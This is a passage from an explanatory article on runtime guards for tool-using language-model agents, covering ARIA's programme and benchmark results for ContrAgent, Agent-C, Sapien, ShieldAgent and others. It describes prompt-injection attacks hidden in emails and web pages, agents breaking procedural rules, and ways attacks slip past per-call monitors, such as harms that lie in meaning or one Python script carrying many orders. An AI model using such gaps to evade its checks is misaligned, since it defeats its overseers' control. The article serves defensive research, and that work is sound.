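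The laboratory can repair the model by counting every liquid as solvent unless it appears on a list of exemptions. The check then refuses the degreaser, but it also refuses distilled water until somebody exempts it. Forgetting to list a liquid now causes a delay instead of a violation, though a mistaken exemption would make a violation possible again. Some researchers ARIA funds are working on general tools for this, and according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams aim to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains.

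Another safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. Ammann includes such run-time checks among the programme's goals. If the model predicts between 40 and 45 litres of stock and a stocktake finds 60, the model is missing something, and the check can refuse orders until staff find out what. The comparison would reveal a drum that a colleague carried in, but not a degreaser that nobody thinks to count.

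### The objection that no model is complete

A laboratory can list the liquids it buys, but nobody can list every way in which an agent with general internet access might lead to serious harm by influencing people, companies and other software.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that safety methods that depend on the state of the world fail in open-ended environments, where the state is hard to define, represent or observe. Monitoring only the important parts of the state doesn't solve the problem for the most extreme risks, such as human extinction, because we don't know everything that could directly cause them and so can't choose what to monitor.

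The same objection applies to guaranteed safe AI, since a proof covers only the harms that its world model can represent. Ammann, who supports the approach, acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof can be no better than its specification and assumptions, and that these are still hard to get right for real systems. AI can speed up the search for proofs, but in the degreaser example a faster proof would still show only that the agent obeys the wrong formula.

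### Limiting the number of actions

Osogami proposes to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. A regulator would allow sequences of *T* actions if there is enough evidence that all shorter sequences carry very low risk. An agent that needs more than *T* actions would have to consult a person and continue under supervision. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

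The count could include only steps that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not internal steps such as generating a word. If several agents work together, it would cover their joint actions.

The solvent example shows a weakness in this reasoning. If the store starts empty and each order is for 10 litres, every sequence of up to ten orders is safe. That evidence would justify allowing eleven, but the eleventh order exceeds the store's 100-litre limit. Osogami's limit is deliberately independent of the initial state because the dependence may not be significant in practice, but if the store already holds 95 litres, the first order takes it over 100. If the count restarts after each human review, the agent can order 100 litres per review unless the reviewer also checks the total.

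Limiting the number of actions does help with unknown routes if each action has a known maximum size. If the agent may place at most five orders between full stocktakes, each for at most 10 litres of any liquid, it can't add more than 50 litres of any liquid in that period, whether or not the liquid is on a list. The number of actions then serves as another accumulator, and tracking it requires very little knowledge of the world.

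Osogami describes the proposal as a baseline for further research and accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk. The proposal also does not yet address agents that happen to collaborate without communicating.

### Narrow domains, wide margins and chokepoints

One reply to the completeness objection is to seek guarantees only where people can describe the relevant state. Software is a good candidate, because its designers decide what the state contains. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The test systems included a manned helicopter.

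Conservative limits can cover some of what a model leaves out. If 100 litres is dangerous, the laboratory can set the cap at 50 and tolerate up to 50 litres from unknown sources. This gives up half the useful capacity, and the laboratory still needs some reason to believe that the unknown sources add no more than 50 litres.

The laboratory can also look for a physical chokepoint shared by many routes. If everything enters through one loading dock, a scale there can weigh each delivery whatever its label says. The scale would count the degreaser and the colleague's drum, so the model needs only an accurate account of one door instead of a list of every chemical and supplier. This is the most convincing reply for solvents, and it could also work for money that has to leave through one account. It works less well for information, because a gateway can count an agent's emails but can't measure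 their harm, and one short message may do more harm than a thousand others.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's programme has moved towards a narrower domain. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, it has redirected £18 million, originally set aside for adapting AI models, to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

The programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on *cyber-physical* systems, in which software controls physical processes, as in a power grid. It had wanted to show a much safer way to deploy AI in such systems than a general chat interface. The reason given on the programme's page is that the rapid progress of frontier AI disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. The first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. One of those teams has interviewed more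 than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, which makes it the closest of ARIA's projects to the solvent store.

Ammann's programme now prioritises cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects, with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the interview that ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple favoured starting with a demonstration of a formally verified firewall that would protect connections between sites such as power stations and water systems. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director.

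Research on trajectory-level rules continues. ARIA lists a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic as active, and the programme still aims to express limits such as a maximum probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann's thesis leaves open how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields, and whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027.

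## Tests on language-model agents that use tools

In a language-model agent, the model writes each tool call as text and other software carries it out. A per-step check can sit between the two. Since 2025, several research groups have built such checks and tested them on simulated customer service, office work, household chores and driving.

### How ContrAgent checks a call

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent to apply temporal logic to tool calls. It first reduces each call to a set of *predicates*, statements that ordinary code can mark true or false, such as "the agent is calling the refund tool", "the amount is at most $42" and "the caller holds this permission". A finite automaton then reads these truth values and moves to its next state, without involving a language model in the decision.

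Running quantities are tracked outside the automaton. If a rule allows at most two transfers, a separate counter records how many the agent has made, and the automaton receives only whether the count is still within the limit. Raising the limit to 200 therefore adds no states to the automaton.

Suppose a rule requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. The agent gets approval and then proposes a refund of $50. Nothing later could make this acceptable, so ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the trace and returns a short explanation. The agent can then try again. For an obligation with no deadline, such as sending a confirmation after a refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent never sends the confirmation.

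Each rule, which Xiao and colleagues call a *contract*, combines an *assumption* about what the agent's surroundings must supply with a *guarantee* of what the agent must do in return. In the solvent store, a faulty reading from the level sensor would break an assumption, while the agent would break a guarantee if it ignored a correct reading when placing an order. ContrAgent intervenes in both cases, but the operator can use the distinction to decide whether to repair the sensor or investigate the agent.

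### Results on procedures and injected instructions

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
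|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The language-model judge matched ContrAgent's safety only by also stopping most of the legitimate work. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked well when the procedure was short. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. Prompting also depended on the model. On a weaker version of Gemini, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

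ContrAgent did less well on a replay of 5,435 unsafe runs that 23 models had produced on the same benchmark. Its rules caught 75% of them. Xiao and colleagues checked whether it had misread the calls, but correcting the most influential predicate added only 0.3 percentage points. The remaining misses were violations that no rule in the library covered. This gap matters less in practice for stronger models, which break the procedures much less often. The sample included 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 14 by GPT-5.

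A second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, calendar entries and search results that an agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models on it. Their rules block an action if its target, such as a payee, came from a tool's output and isn't one the task legitimately needs. The rules reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which wouldn't be available in real use. Rules learned from recorded attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks and present the figure only as a diagnostic.

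Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to grade finished runs on τ²-bench, which scores customer-service agents by whether the database ends up in the right state. Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. It never completed all four attempts at a task without breaking a procedural rule.

Most of those violations were minor. All three policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in at least 97% of its successful runs. If that rule is ignored, its clean success rate in the retail domain is 59%, almost the same as its ordinary score of 60%. In the airline domain, its clean success rate is 26% and its ordinary score is 36%, so some successful runs also broke more substantial rules. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini broke a different rule by acting before it looked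 up the customer's data usage.

### Rules about the present and rules about the past

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simpler language. Each rule has a trigger event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The condition for a proposed action depends on that action and the current state. For example, a rule that lets a household robot pour water only into objects on a list of suitable ones stops it from pouring a mug of water over a laptop.

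With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten household categories, but completion of safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. It also intercepted more than 90% of risky programs and prevented every violation in a set of driving scenarios. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

Enforcing a rule such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order" requires a record of earlier calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps the full trace of calls and results. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, require a sequence of calls, or place a restriction on every call to a particular tool.

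When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weights model, it can go back to the point where the call began and generate a different one. With a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities, it has to prompt the model again from the start. A small model completed 42% of the retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second.

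Agent-C can also look up facts that are not in the trace. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The rule calls a function that compares the proposed account with the payment method in the order database, so Agent-C blocks the refund. The method assumes that nothing else changes the database in the meantime. Several agents sharing a budget would violate that assumption, which is the problem MasuGate addresses.

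Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a written policy. The table shows results for 115 retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model.

| Safeguard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
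| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C allows only calls compatible with the encoded rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, but part of it comes from the scoring, which gives an unguarded agent no credit for a task it completed by breaking a rule. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with the same model (39% against 36%).

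Stronger models also benefited, especially when customers tried to get around the policy. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C.

### A new policy for each task

A general-purpose assistant can't rely on one fixed set of rules, because whether it should send money, for example, depends on whether the user asked it to refund a friend or summarize the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions hidden in an email can't influence the policy.

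A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted calls, and it can store the result of one call and use it to check another. If the user asks to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list and only in the amount received. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page, the policy permits the agent to fetch the page and leaves a gap for later rules, which Sapien adds once it has the page's contents.

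Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, a harsher assumption than in the AgentDojo replay, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote them. Lists of permitted tools, also written for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%.

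The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task itself required. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the lists ruled out 32%. With Sapien, agents completed at most 5 fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo. Writing policies takes time, which raised the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

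### Checks that estimate probabilities

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents. Because some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, the system gives each one a weight learned from labelled examples. It then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the proposed action, and permits the action if the difference reaches a threshold.

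This comparison uses the present step as its baseline, so if the threshold tolerates a slight decline, a long series of them could pass one at a time, as in the earlier examples of drift. ShieldAgent keeps the history of the current sequence of actions but discards it after verifying the sequence, so it cannot add up the declines later.

ShieldAgent classified about 91% of runs correctly on its developers' own benchmark. It also improved compliance when it advised an agent during web tasks, but it did not guarantee compliance. Among the tasks the agent completed on the software-development site GitLab, the share that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51%.

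*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to predict violations. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few predicates, such as "stove on" and "in the kitchen", and learns from past runs how often one combination leads to another. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the required minimum is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. For rules with deadlines, it also keeps a countdown, which is a small accumulator.

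In household tests, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robot still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent outright reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms. The driving models were learned from only 30 runs per scenario, too few for the statistical guarantee that the method can offer in principle. The prediction also assumes that the predicates contain all the information needed to estimate the risk. If they leave out a total that affects the risk, the probability will be wrong however many runs the system learns from.

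### What each system would need for the solvent cap

None of the six papers tests a cap like the laboratory's 100-litre limit on total purchases, but their designs suggest what each system would need to enforce that limit.

| System | What it keeps between calls | What the cap would require |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Current state | A condition that reads the running total from the purchasing system |
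| ContrAgent | Automaton states, stored facts and counters | A new counter for litres |
| Agent-C | Full trace, with access to the tools' data | A function that looks up the running total |
| Sapien | Results of earlier calls in the task | A function that adds up the orders |
| ShieldAgent | History of the current sequence | A predicate for "this order would exceed the cap" |
| ProbGuard | Current combination of predicates | Predicates for ranges of the total |

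ContrAgent comes closest, but its published counters track calls, tokens, elapsed time and similar quantities, not sums of an amount such as litres. Counting calls is enough only if every order is the same size. Sapien writes a separate policy for each task and ContrAgent's counters belong to one session, so both would also have to load the total from permanent storage at the start of each task or session.

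### What the benchmarks leave out

The rules in these tests mostly concern the order of steps, permission, the origin of data and the values in a single call. These are common sources of harm, and the results show that a check with some memory handles them better than one without. But we can learn very little from these tests about harms that build up slowly.

Only one test in the six papers is designed to check a count. Xiao and colleagues constructed a trace that breaks the rule "at most two transfers" although each transfer is acceptable alone. ContrAgent caught the violation, which a guard without memory can't do. SOPBench also includes numerical thresholds, but the paper gives no separate result for limits that add up over several calls. ShieldAgent's benchmark has a category called "long-term risks", but each case is a single web task. No test in these papers includes a rolling 30-day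 total, a stockpile or a target that drifts by a few per cent a month.

The benchmarks also treat tasks as separate episodes. A check that kept no record between tasks would therefore score no worse on them, although in the laboratory it would allow 100 litres per session. The evaluations of LoopHarness and MasuGate cover attacks across sessions and shared budgets, but the systems' own developers designed those experiments.

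A better test would use pairs of histories with identical orders, as in the earlier example where the eleventh order is harmless only if staff have been using the solvent. A check that reads only the orders would get one history in each pair wrong. Spreading the orders over eleven sessions would expose checks that reset their totals between sessions. To test for drift, a target could rise by 5% a month in one history of a pair and move up and down by the same amount in the other.

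### Harms that the calls don't reveal

Some harms involve no tool call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% never made the agent issue a malicious call. Some diverted the agent from its task or put the attacker's message in its reply to the user. Tiffany and colleagues found the same weakness in Sapien. Of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien allowed, 36% shared one goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence.

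In the other 18% of ContrAgent's misses, the agent did make a harmful call, but every argument in it was a legitimate value. For example, an agent could make the wrong payment to an approved supplier.

The harm often lies in the meaning of a text. In one Toolathlon attack, the agent's task is to summarize interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so a rule about tool calls doesn't catch the attack. Attacks that depend on meaning made up 82% of those that Sapien allowed on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon.

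A different problem is that a single call to a very general tool can carry out many actions. If the agent can run any Python program, it could place eleven orders with one script, and a check that counts tool calls would record only one call. Tiffany and colleagues therefore disabled the general Python tool in their Toolathlon tests. They recommend giving agents narrow tools whose arguments show what a call will do.

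### Learned judges beside formal rules

A language model can at least attempt to judge whether a summary is faithful, which a counter cannot do. Results on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded agent runs, give some evidence that this helps. ContrAgent's combined score for precision and recall was 92%, compared with about 89% for human reviewers and 74% for GPT-4o. AgentAuditor, which gives a language-model judge access to a memory of past cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against a language-model filter that removes unnecessary tools, compared with 11.1% against ContrAgent. The agent completed the same share of ordinary tasks with either safeguard.

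The case against judges is that they are slower, less consistent and open to manipulation. That filter takes about half a second per call, while ContrAgent takes 0.16 milliseconds. On SOPBench, results for the model-based safeguards varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between repeated trials, while ContrAgent's varied by at most 0.4. A judge that reads an attacker's text can also be manipulated by the same instructions as the agent. A judge with broad authority to block may leave an agent unable to do its job, as the results for SOPBench and DynaGuard show.

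Most of these systems still used language models to help write the formal rules. Kamath and colleagues found that rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as well as their own on the retail tasks. But in 16% of the attacks that got past Sapien on Toolathlon, the generated policy was looser than it needed to be. For example, it might permit changes anywhere in a folder instead of to one file. However, a person can read and correct written rules before the agent starts, as Xiao and colleagues did with their library.

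Sapien combines the two approaches by letting a judge tighten a rule but never loosen it. If the user asks for a summary of some notes to go to Alice, ordinary code ensures that the agent reads the notes and sends one email, to Alice's address. A language model then judges only whether the email faithfully summarises the notes. An attacker who fools it can send Alice a misleading summary but can't send the notes to anyone else. When Tiffany and colleagues calculated their security figures, they assumed that attackers would fool every judge, so the 93% to 95% on AgentDojo doesn't depend on the judges. The judges can still block legitimate work. One blocked a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment.

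The same division would suit the solvent store. A language model could help recognise that a degreaser is a substitute for the solvent, while ordinary code keeps the total. If the model is allowed to add products to the list of counted products but not remove any, its mistakes can delay an order or miss a substitute, but they can't weaken the limit on products already listed.
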